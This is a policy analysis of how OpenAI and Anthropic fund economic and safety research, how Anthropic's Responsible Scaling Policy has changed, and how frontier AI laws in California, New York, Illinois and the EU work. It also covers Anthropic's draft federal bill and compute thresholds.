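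The other nine ideas are about safety and accountability. Several would apply directly to OpenAI, so the paper covers what AI developers should do as well as how everyone else should adapt. Companies would report failures and near-misses to the authorities, adopt corporate governance that protects the public interest, and help plan how to contain a dangerous system. A few of the most capable models might eventually need audits before and after release. SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed, would also have required audits. None of the 20 summaries mentions liability or competition law.

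Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, collected policy specialists' reactions to the paper. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, thought it deserved serious attention as agenda-setting and agreed that governments were behind, but warned that its proposals would leave OpenAI with considerable freedom, "under constraints it has largely helped define". Soribel Feliz, who advised the Senate on AI in 2023 and 2024, said that most of the ideas had already come up at the Senate's nine forums on AI policy and lacked a mechanism for carrying them out. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that has clashed with OpenAI, liked the proposals on audits and incident reports, but pointed out that a super PAC backed by OpenAI's president was campaigning against the sponsor of New York's AI safety law.

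Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, criticized the paper most harshly. He argued that changes this large would need enormous political effort and wouldn't emerge on their own as an alternative to regulation, so the paper was public relations that gave cover to "regulatory nihilism". The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, made nearly the opposite complaint, that OpenAI was inviting "vast new government powers" and a cartel-like entanglement of business with the state.

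Leicht expects the paper to achieve too little, while the Institute fears it will achieve too much. If Leicht is right, the paper helps OpenAI only insofar as it delays stricter rules. To show such a delay, a critic would need to find lawmakers who dropped or postponed a bill because of the paper, and none of the people Goldman quoted gave an example.

### OpenAI's grants, data and foundation

OpenAI offered grants of up to $100,000 for research on these ideas. Its application form, *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), required applicants to name the proposals from the April paper that their work would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". The inclusion of "challenge" is to OpenAI's credit, because it let an economist apply for money to show that a public wealth fund would fail. But a lawyer who thought the paper's main fault was leaving out liability had no proposal to name. OpenAI's announcement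 in April had also invited work on "related policy ideas".

More than 400 people and organisations responded, and in August OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) named 14 winning projects. They share $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in API credits. Chalfant pointed out in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (2026) that the recipients range across the political spectrum. The conservative American Enterprise Institute, for example, will work with the liberal Urban Institute on job disruption.

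Economists can also get access to OpenAI's data through the Economic Research Exchange, which OpenAI (2026) launched in June 2026. It pays $25,000 to the lead researchers and $7,500 a month for an assistant, for a total of $115,000 on a year-long project. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and see approved usage data, but never users' conversations. They design and run the analysis, show OpenAI their interim findings, and publish through a review process agreed with the company. After Tom Cunningham's complaint that OpenAI's in-house economists were drifting into advocacy, the company would benefit from working with outsiders who openly disagree with it.

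One of the ten research questions the Exchange lists covers market concentration, barriers to entry and dependence on platforms, which is closer to competition policy than anything else in these programmes. An economist could, in principle, use OpenAI's own records to study whether other businesses have come to depend on OpenAI. A competition authority would find such a study useful, although research on how concentrated a market has become does not address what the authority should do about it.

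The largest sum, $250 million, comes from the OpenAI Foundation. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba divide the programme into measuring AI's economic effects, helping workers and communities through near-term disruption, and designing longer-term ways to share the gains. They want to know whether the value AI creates goes to workers, customers, governments or the owners of capital, and they list taxes on windfall profits and public wealth funds among the ideas worth testing. The Foundation expected to announce its first initiatives later in 2026. It holds OpenAI shares, so its wealth depends partly on policies its grantees will study.

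### Whose conduct would change

One way to test the critics' claim is to ask who would have to behave differently if a government adopted each item that Anthropic or OpenAI is paying people to study. Because nearly every policy needs a government to enact it, governments count only if they would also have to change their own taxes, spending, services or oversight. "Employers" here means any organisation that decides how its staff use AI. Developers count if they would have to build, release, report or share something differently.

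Anthropic's fund has published priorities but no list of projects, so the priorities have to stand in for them.

| Anthropic's priority | Who would mainly have to act | Doubtful points |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the workplace | Employers | Governments would pay for any tax credits |
| Help with changing jobs | Workers | Governments would fund many of the programmes |
| Income support | Governments | None |
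| Worker stakes in AI-driven growth | Governments | Developers might pay, through taxes or shares |
| Public investment | Governments | None |

OpenAI has published a summary of each project.

| Recipient of OpenAI's grant | Subject | Who would mainly have to act | Doubtful points |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Enterprise Institute | Plans for three levels of job disruption | Governments | Workers, if the plans rely on retraining |
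| Centre for European Policy Studies | Safety nets and shared productivity gains in Europe | Governments | None |
| European Centre for International Political Economy | Wider ownership of productive assets | Governments | Employers or developers, if they give up shares |
| Abundance Institute | Power supply for data centres | Governments | Developers, if states demand local benefits |
| Progressive Policy Institute | Benefits that follow the person | Governments | Employers, which provide many benefits now |
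| Tax Foundation | Taxation as AI spreads | Governments | Developers, as taxpayers |
| Windfall Trust | Working groups on economic policy | Governments | Developers, if the groups take up taxes on AI |
| Instituto de Matemática Pura e Aplicada | AI in mathematical research | Employers | Research institutes fit the category loosely |
| Hospital das Clínicas, São Paulo | AI for clinical records | Employers | The hospitals are public |
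| Institute for Security and Technology | Warning signs and responses for self-improving AI | Developers | Governments would share in the response |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Sharing information on AI and biological risk | Developers | Governments might do the sharing |
| Council on Strategic Risks | AI safety training for security officials | Governments | None |
| Nanyang Technological University | Simulating how households respond to policy | Governments | None |
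| Yonsei University | Measuring the quality of parliamentary oversight | Governments | None |

Governments would have to take most of the action in three of Anthropic's five priorities and ten of OpenAI's 14 projects. Employers would have to do so in one of Anthropic's priorities and two of OpenAI's projects, and workers in one of Anthropic's priorities. Developers would have to do so in two of OpenAI's projects and none of Anthropic's priorities.

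Classifying the doubtful cases differently could change these numbers considerably. If everyone who might end up paying counted as having to act, the developers' total would rise to six of OpenAI's projects and one of Anthropic's priorities. Taxes are the hardest to classify, because a tax on computing power changes what a government collects and what a developer spends, and possibly what the developer builds.

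Incident reporting is also hard to classify. The Institute for Security and Technology will define dangerous self-modification and write a common vocabulary that developers can use to report incidents to each other. This would change developers' conduct only if they chose to use it. The summary of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's project doesn't specify who would share information with whom, and if the sharing turns out to be between governments, OpenAI's total falls to one. The counts also don't reflect money, since one Anthropic priority could receive more than all 14 of OpenAI's projects combined.

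None of the five priorities or 14 projects is about liability, competition enforcement or limits on development, the three subjects critics say are neglected. Two projects come close. The Tax Foundation will consider effects on competition when it compares taxes, and the Institute for Security and Technology's scheme for escalating warnings could in theory end with a developer stopping work on a system.

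OpenAI's April paper proposed audits for the most capable models and changes to corporate governance. These are two of the proposals that would constrain OpenAI most, but neither is the main subject of a winning project. The applications OpenAI rejected would show whether anyone proposed to study them.

### Adapting to AI, or slowing it down

Much of the language in these programmes takes AI's arrival for granted. OpenAI asked grant applicants to explain why their questions mattered to a people-first "transition to superintelligence", which left little room for applicants who opposed one. Anthropic describes its fund as a way to "prepare society" for AI's economic impacts.

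The tables give little support to the claim that developers are asking workers to do the adapting. Only one of the 19 items falls mainly on workers, and OpenAI and Anthropic put most of the burden on the state. Economists doing this kind of research also normally take the technology as given. For example, they can study unemployment insurance in a steel town without asking whether anyone should have built the rival steelworks.

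The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, which is not an AI developer, also wrote of harnessing AI's potential in its 2024 call for research proposals, *Promoting competition and supporting workers in an era of AI innovation*. It therefore accepts AI's arrival about as readily as OpenAI does, but it adds a request for policies "ensuring robust competition". Although this is only one funder, the comparison suggests that the subjects a developer leaves out are better evidence of its influence than the assumption that AI is coming.

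Anthropic's policy position goes further than the research it funds. In the Economic Policy Framework published alongside the fund in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) sorts its recommendations by the US unemployment rate. At about 5%, it recommends giving Americans investment accounts and insuring them against falls in wages, among other measures. At about 10%, it recommends extending unemployment insurance and paying for basic needs. If disruption at the 10% level exceeded what the economy could absorb, Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives that "manage the pace of displacement", provided they applied to every firm, because any firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. It also wants AI developers to be required to report how customers deploy their models and what happens to the workforce. Separately, its proposals would let the government "block or deter"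 the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, as Huamani reported.

Anthropic accepts rules on the pace of change but has not made them a research priority. The closest items on the fund's agenda are evaluations of tax credits for employers that keep their staff and of requirements that employers share the cost of training. Both policies would slow displacement by changing what employers do. The agenda has nothing on how a government might slow the release of new models if unemployment reached 10%, what that would cost, or how officials would know when to stop. Randomised trials can't answer these hard economic questions, which may be why they are absent, but $200 million could fund a lot of modelling to study them.

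### Proposals to tax AI

Anthropic has published proposals that would cost it a great deal, which is the best evidence against the critics. In October 2025 it set out nine groups of economic policies, mostly from outside economists and policy specialists. Some suited Anthropic very well, such as faster permits for data centres and power lines, which it has long lobbied for and which it listed among the policies worth considering in nearly all scenarios. Others would be expensive for it, including taxes on tokens and computing power, national wealth funds with stakes in AI, and an annual tax on business wealth.

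The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood explain why the best tax might change over time. While people do most of the consuming, a government could tax the tokens that AI companies sell them, much as it taxes other purchases. If AI systems became major consumers of the economy's resources, a tax on human customers would miss most of the activity, and a tax on computing hardware might work better. However, a hardware tax discourages investment in the machines that produce the growth.

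If a developer sells $10 billion of tokens a year, a 5% tax on those sales comes to $500 million. If it can pass on $300 million of that through higher prices, and ignoring any lost sales, it bears the other $200 million itself, so each year it would pay as much as Anthropic has put into its research fund in total. Economists call this division between developer and customers the incidence of the tax, and Anthropic acknowledges in its research agenda that nobody has good evidence on it for taxes of this kind. A token tax also has the attraction of rising in proportion to sales, so it doesn't give large developers the advantage over smaller rivals that a fixed compliance cost would.

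The wealth tax could cost more. David Gamage, a tax specialist, suggested taxing a business's value at a low annual rate, alongside the tax on its income, because avoiding both taxes is harder than avoiding one. He compares this to an investment manager charging a percentage of assets as well as a share of profits. At a rate of 0.5%, a company worth $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation in May 2026, would owe about $4.8 billion a year whether or not it made a profit.

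Anthropic wrote that taxes on tokens and computing power "deserve serious study" even though they would reduce its own revenue and profit. This is evidence against the idea that developers support only research that is in their financial interest. But Anthropic also said that the nine groups of ideas were not necessarily its own positions, and its later framework is more cautious. In October it had listed these taxes among the ideas for moderate scenarios. In June it named levies on AI use only as candidates for the most extreme scenario, with unemployment above historical peaks (the US rate was then 4.3%), and wrote that it was not yet ready to advocate specific policies for that case. The headline on Huamani's article, which said Anthropic was proposing to tax itself, therefore overstated the company's position.

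An AI developer risks little by supporting a tax that would begin only after AI has caused mass unemployment, because the developer would probably be enormously profitable by then. The proposals are still somewhat useful to people who want the tax sooner. A senator who introduces a bill to tax tokens next year can quote Anthropic's post to support it, and the company's lobbyists would have to explain what had changed if they opposed it.

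Public ownership has more immediate backing. Anthropic's framework would start investment accounts while unemployment is still low and allow shares in AI companies to fund them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed a public stake in AI companies with Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Huamani. The cost to developers depends on whether they give the shares away or the government buys them. If the government pays the market price, existing shareholders lose nothing and gain a very large buyer for their stock.

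Salvaggio objects instead that OpenAI's fund would enrol every citizen in a kind of AI mutual fund and tie social programmes to the industry's success. Suppose a public fund owned 5% of AI companies worth $2 trillion, a stake of $100 billion. If a strict liability law or a competition ruling cut the companies' value by a tenth, the public would lose $10 billion, and the companies' lobbyists would certainly cite that loss. Supporters can answer that governments already tax company profits and still regulate those companies. A fund that also held shares in many other industries would have less reason to protect the AI industry.

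Developers' funding of research on taxes and public stakes shows that they will pay to study policies that would take some of their money, but not that they will pay to study policies that would restrict what they do. A company can build whatever it likes under a token tax as long as it pays, whereas a limit on development applies however rich the company is.

It's too early to judge this research's findings. OpenAI's 14 projects will report in 2027, and *Economic Futures*, the web page for Anthropic's fund, lists no grantees or results. In its forthcoming white paper, the Tax Foundation will judge taxes partly by their neutrality, the principle that a tax shouldn't single out particular activities, which tends to count against a tax on AI alone. If the white paper recommends one anyway, that would be good evidence that OpenAI's funding hadn't swayed the conclusion in its favor. A recommendation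 against it would reveal much less about the funding's influence, because the Tax Foundation might well have reached the same view without the grant.

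## Voluntary safety frameworks

Voluntary safety frameworks concern what AI developers themselves do, whereas governments would carry out most of the economic policies that Anthropic and OpenAI pay people to study. Because a developer writes its own framework and can revise it, critics often call the frameworks a way to avoid regulation. But three American states and the European Union have since made parts of them compulsory, and some of the researchers behind the idea wanted governments to consider stronger powers than those laws contain.

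### How a framework works

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The latest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It works roughly like this:

1. Anthropic names a capability to watch for. One example is the ability to give significant help to people with an undergraduate science degree who want to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
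2. It tests its models for that capability.
3. If a model has the capability, Anthropic owes certain safeguards. For these weapons they include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model.
4. Anthropic can revise any of this. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

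The second step is vague because Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its most exact threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company would also consider the threshold met if it observed or expected a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automated research. For example, if developers normally triple both their computing power and what they get out of each unit of it in a year, the yearly gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

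On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a document dated one day earlier said Anthropic's newest released model had probably not met it. These statements can both be true, but the difference affects whether outside review is compulsory. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over the threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. A declaration about future models therefore need not trigger a review, although the trust can request one at any time. At this threshold, Anthropic promises better security, closer monitoring of its own AI development, and more testing and reporting,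 but it does not promise to stop.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised more than the current one. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed Anthropic not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with a list of measures it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace. It still promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else.

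That reasoning is coherent, and Anthropic explained the change openly. But a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, which is when Anthropic no longer makes it. The company's argument also supports regulation, since a law could stop every developer at once. Anthropic accepts this, writing that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

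Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some of the smaller edits also loosened it. In May 2025, the company widened the group of insiders that its security standard need not protect against, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. A 2024 review found that one round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline, and Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) discloses both changes in its log, along with other lapses that it says posed minimal risk. It argues, perhaps rightly, that the longer interval avoids rushed tests, but a company under a legal deadline would have had to persuade a regulator before extending it.

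### The researchers who wanted more than this

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues set out much of the thinking behind such frameworks in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), two months before Anthropic published its first policy. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly in new models, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that capabilities spread quickly. They proposed that developers assess risks before release, let outsiders examine their models, base release decisions on the results, and keep monitoring the models afterwards.

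Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step, but argued that governments would need to help create the standards and make sure companies complied. They wanted developers to register with regulators and report to them, and they discussed licensing, under which a developer would need official permission to release a frontier model or even to develop one.

AI developers supported the paper at least by employing some of its authors. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the other 18 authors included Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and staff of Microsoft and the research arm of the developer Cohere. Another author, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that relies mainly on philanthropic money. Two of the other institutions on the paper, Brookings and the Center for a New American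 Security, joined Google's think-tank fund two months later.

This paper's discussion of licensing is evidence against the claim that developers' involvement always pushes research towards voluntary rules. A critic can answer that licences would have kept out smaller rivals, but that is the opposite charge and needs its own evidence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which Anderljung co-wrote, also fits the claim poorly. It discloses that one author's spouse owned shares in a frontier AI company. The paper distinguishes a capability threshold, such as being able to help with a weapon, from a risk threshold, which is a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may become. It recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds. It also describes regulators as the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is too much, which a shareholder in an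 AI company would have little financial reason to want.

Companies adopted the proposals from this research that they could carry out alone. METR, a non-profit evaluator, promoted the idea of responsible scaling policies and advised Anthropic on its first one. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish their own frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, though they faced no fines for breaking the promise.

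### How the frameworks became law

After vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Newsom convened a working group on frontier models. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later joined Anthropic's trust, helped lead the group. Its June 2025 report became the basis for a new bill, SB 53. Anthropic supported the bill, which State Assembly analysts called "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed a compute threshold. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten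 subjects, including how it defines dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors.

The developer mostly decides what to say on those subjects, and an honest description of a weak approach would seem to satisfy the law. The developer can also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The firmer duties are about information. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers.

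The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer that makes $10 billion a year. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty ten times as large for a first offence involving harm from a model trained with $100 million of computing power.

New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act of 2025, which would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced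 the text with one modelled on California's and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. But New York added an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do so. Independent experts drafted it with comments from developers, academics and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show that it meets the Act in some other way. Signatories write a framework that states in advance what level of risk they would accept, and send it to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the Act's timetable,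 the Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models in August 2026.

| | California (in force) | New York (from January 2027) | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer write a framework and follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs the code |
| Who sets the danger thresholds? | The developer | The developer | The developer, with Commission oversight |
| Must outsiders assess the model? | No | No | Usually, under the code |
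| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Can officials stop a release under this law? | No | No | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

Illinois has gone further on outside scrutiny. Its Senate Bill 315 requires an annual independent audit of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

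These laws do not make every published commitment enforceable. Anthropic explains in a footnote to its policy that it addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. A developer can therefore keep an ambitious public framework that it is free to abandon and a more modest one that the attorney general can enforce. The ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it still limits what the developer can claim about the ambitious framework. But a company that announces a safety goal and later drops it has not necessarily made a false statement.

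### Do safety techniques keep regulators away?

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that safety techniques that developers present as protective can also help them escape or reshape legal oversight.

A company can use techniques that can protect privacy to argue that an existing privacy law doesn't apply to what it is doing. Yew and Judge's examples include encryption, synthetic data, and federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on users' devices. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) study similar behaviour under the EU's AI Act and call it "avoision", a blend of legal avoidance and illegal evasion. They sort it by whether a company tries to fall outside the Act, qualify for an exemption, or land in a category with lighter duties.

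The other way is to influence future laws, and voluntary safety frameworks can do this. Yew and Judge argue that developers can steer regulators towards industry-controlled standards by releasing models openly, testing them for dangerous capabilities, or training them to behave well. Legislators who might have asked whether a company should release a model at all instead ask whether it ran its tests. The developer also knows more about the tests than anyone in the legislature, which gives it an advantage in any debate over whether they are adequate.

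This argument is about what the techniques do, so it doesn't depend on bad motives. An engineer can build a filter purely to stop people from making weapons, and a lobbyist for the same company can then cite the filter as a reason not to legislate. But the argument is hard to test, because almost any safety measure could have this effect. Critics can accuse a developer of shaping the debate if it tests its models and of recklessness if it doesn't. To show that frameworks held back regulation, a critic would need a case in which lawmakers weakened a rule because the frameworks existed.

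New York is the closest example of developers' voluntary frameworks helping to weaken regulation. The legislature had passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases, but Governor Hochul had it replaced with a law modelled on California's, which credits developers' frameworks in its opening findings. California's milder law gave her an alternative to the ban. Still, her stated objection was that the ban was vague, and she might have cut it even without that alternative, out of concern that it would drive companies out of the state.

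Defenders of the frameworks reply that voluntary practice gave legislators something to make compulsory. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. GovAI has an interest in this account because its researchers helped develop the idea, but SB 53's findings support it. The order of events also supports it, since within about ten months American state law went from requiring developers to follow their own frameworks to requiring outsiders to audit their safety practices. If legislators had been satisfied with frameworks, Illinois would have had no reason to add audits.

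SB 1047 also supports the defenders' case. It combined a written safety protocol with audits and a ban on unreasonably risky releases, so a written framework can be part of a strict law as easily as a lenient one. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it at the urging of several developers. This suggests that lobbying did more than research to determine how strict California's law became. Anderljung and colleagues had put reporting, enforceable standards and licensing before legislators in 2023, and California adopted much of the reporting, some of the enforcement and none of the licensing.

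Funding may still affect which versions of the idea researchers defend. In October 2026, two months after winning its OpenAI grant to study job disruption, the American Enterprise Institute published *Regulating the Frontier*, in which John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This view is convenient for OpenAI, but the report is poor evidence that the grant changed the institute's position, because the grant was for a different subject and the institute had favoured light regulation long before OpenAI existed.

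### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Outsiders could therefore see what a developer that supports regulation wants in the law.

The draft would create binding federal safety rules of a kind that does not yet exist. Outside evaluators would periodically assess each developer and its most advanced models, and would have to report any imminent danger of the kinds listed in the bill to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported that the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses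 the same figures to define catastrophic risk but does not give California the power to block models.

Safety advocates objected mostly to the details. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would set standards for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Anthropic's draft would also let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A developer that can choose its evaluator has no reason to hire the strictest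 one. Banning results-based fees doesn't solve this, because an evaluator can still lose next year's contract.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The court would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluator's, and would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and would stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now.

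Hashim found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including better rules on security and on AI that escapes its developer's control. But the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim took the draft as a sign that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

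Anthropic has a reasonable argument for involving the courts. The executive branch had recently targeted the company, as Hashim acknowledges, and any developer might want a judge to check a hostile official. That doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves, or why a court should weigh the harms of blocking a model but not the harms of allowing it. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft reflected proposals the company had been advocating openly since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

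The draft would burden Anthropic more than having no federal law of this kind, but much less than the FRONTIER Act or several more states following Illinois would. Congress already had the FRONTIER Act before it in October, so those are the more realistic alternatives, and compared with them the draft is convenient for Anthropic, as the critics say. They would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic wants no binding rules, because the draft would have required the company to undergo outside evaluation.

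Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and controls on the pace of frontier development. He rejected a general halt as neither possible nor desirable. But a legal speed limit would still restrict what developers may build, and critics say developers' money keeps such binding limits off the agenda. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that on the same day Anthropic said it would hold back its latest frontier model for six weeks to work on protections, and Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

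The delay will presumably cost Anthropic revenue, so it is better evidence of sincerity than the essay. But it binds no other company, and Anthropic decides when it ends. The revised bill will show how much of Amodei's position Anthropic is willing to be legally bound by, particularly if it lets a regulator set standards and includes the speed limits.

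## Compute thresholds

A law on safety frameworks has to specify which models it covers. California, New York and the European Union do this partly with a compute threshold, and Anthropic's draft federal bill would do the same. Staff at AI developers helped write the papers that recommended such thresholds, and developers benefit if the threshold is so high that few of their models reach it.

### Counting the operations

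Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform to train a model. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about this many operations:

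6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

That is well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but only 36% of the 10²⁶ that most American measures use. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, was about this size. To reach 10²⁶ with the same amount of text, a developer would need about 1.1 trillion parameters.

The thresholds count the total operations used in training, however long it takes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the unit as operations per second, a common mistake. Operations per second measure a computer's speed.

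| Measure | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force |
| President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶, plus a training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, with the fullest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force |
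| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶, plus revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10²⁵ | Draft, under revision |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses large-scale risks, but its developer can argue that it doesn't. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing such risks, and it can change the threshold without new legislation. In California, the legislature would have to amend SB 53 to change the state's threshold.

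The United States has no federal compute threshold in force. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September 2026, but that none had reached the House floor.

### The case for a threshold

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look, but that regulators should use it only as an initial filter. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would have to notify the authorities and test the model, and the results would determine what safeguards it needs.

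Timing is a large part of the argument for compute thresholds. A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, but can't test for dangerous capabilities until there is a model to test. A regulator who relied on tests alone would also have to decide which of the thousands of models released each year to test. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise says lawmakers use compute mainly because it is easy to use, though it accepts that compute is an imperfect way to identify dangerous systems.

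Outsiders can check the figure if they have the right records. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large training run. At that rate, if a customer ran 20,000 of these chips for 90 days, according to a cloud company's records, it used at most about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations there.

A threshold also exempts small companies without having to define "small". If the same chip rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million and 10²⁵ cost about $14 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A university laboratory or an ordinary startup won't accidentally reach 10²⁶.

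Heim and Koessler also consider other measures, including risk estimates, capability tests, parameter count and "effective compute", which adjusts the amount of compute for better algorithms. Effective compute would better reflect how capable a model is, but it requires an estimate of how much the algorithms have improved, and the developer knows most about that.

### Who wrote the research, and who paid for it

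Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler both worked at GovAI. Heim was also one of the 19 authors of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in February 2024 and is the field's most influential paper. They came from three kinds of institution:

- At least five worked at OpenAI, including the first author, Girish Sastry, and Miles Brundage.
- Several worked at institutes that live largely on donations, including Heim and Markus Anderljung of GovAI.
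- Others held university posts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, the economist Diane Coyle in Cambridge and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield in Toronto.

Some authors fit more than one group. Hadfield, for example, had also advised OpenAI on policy.

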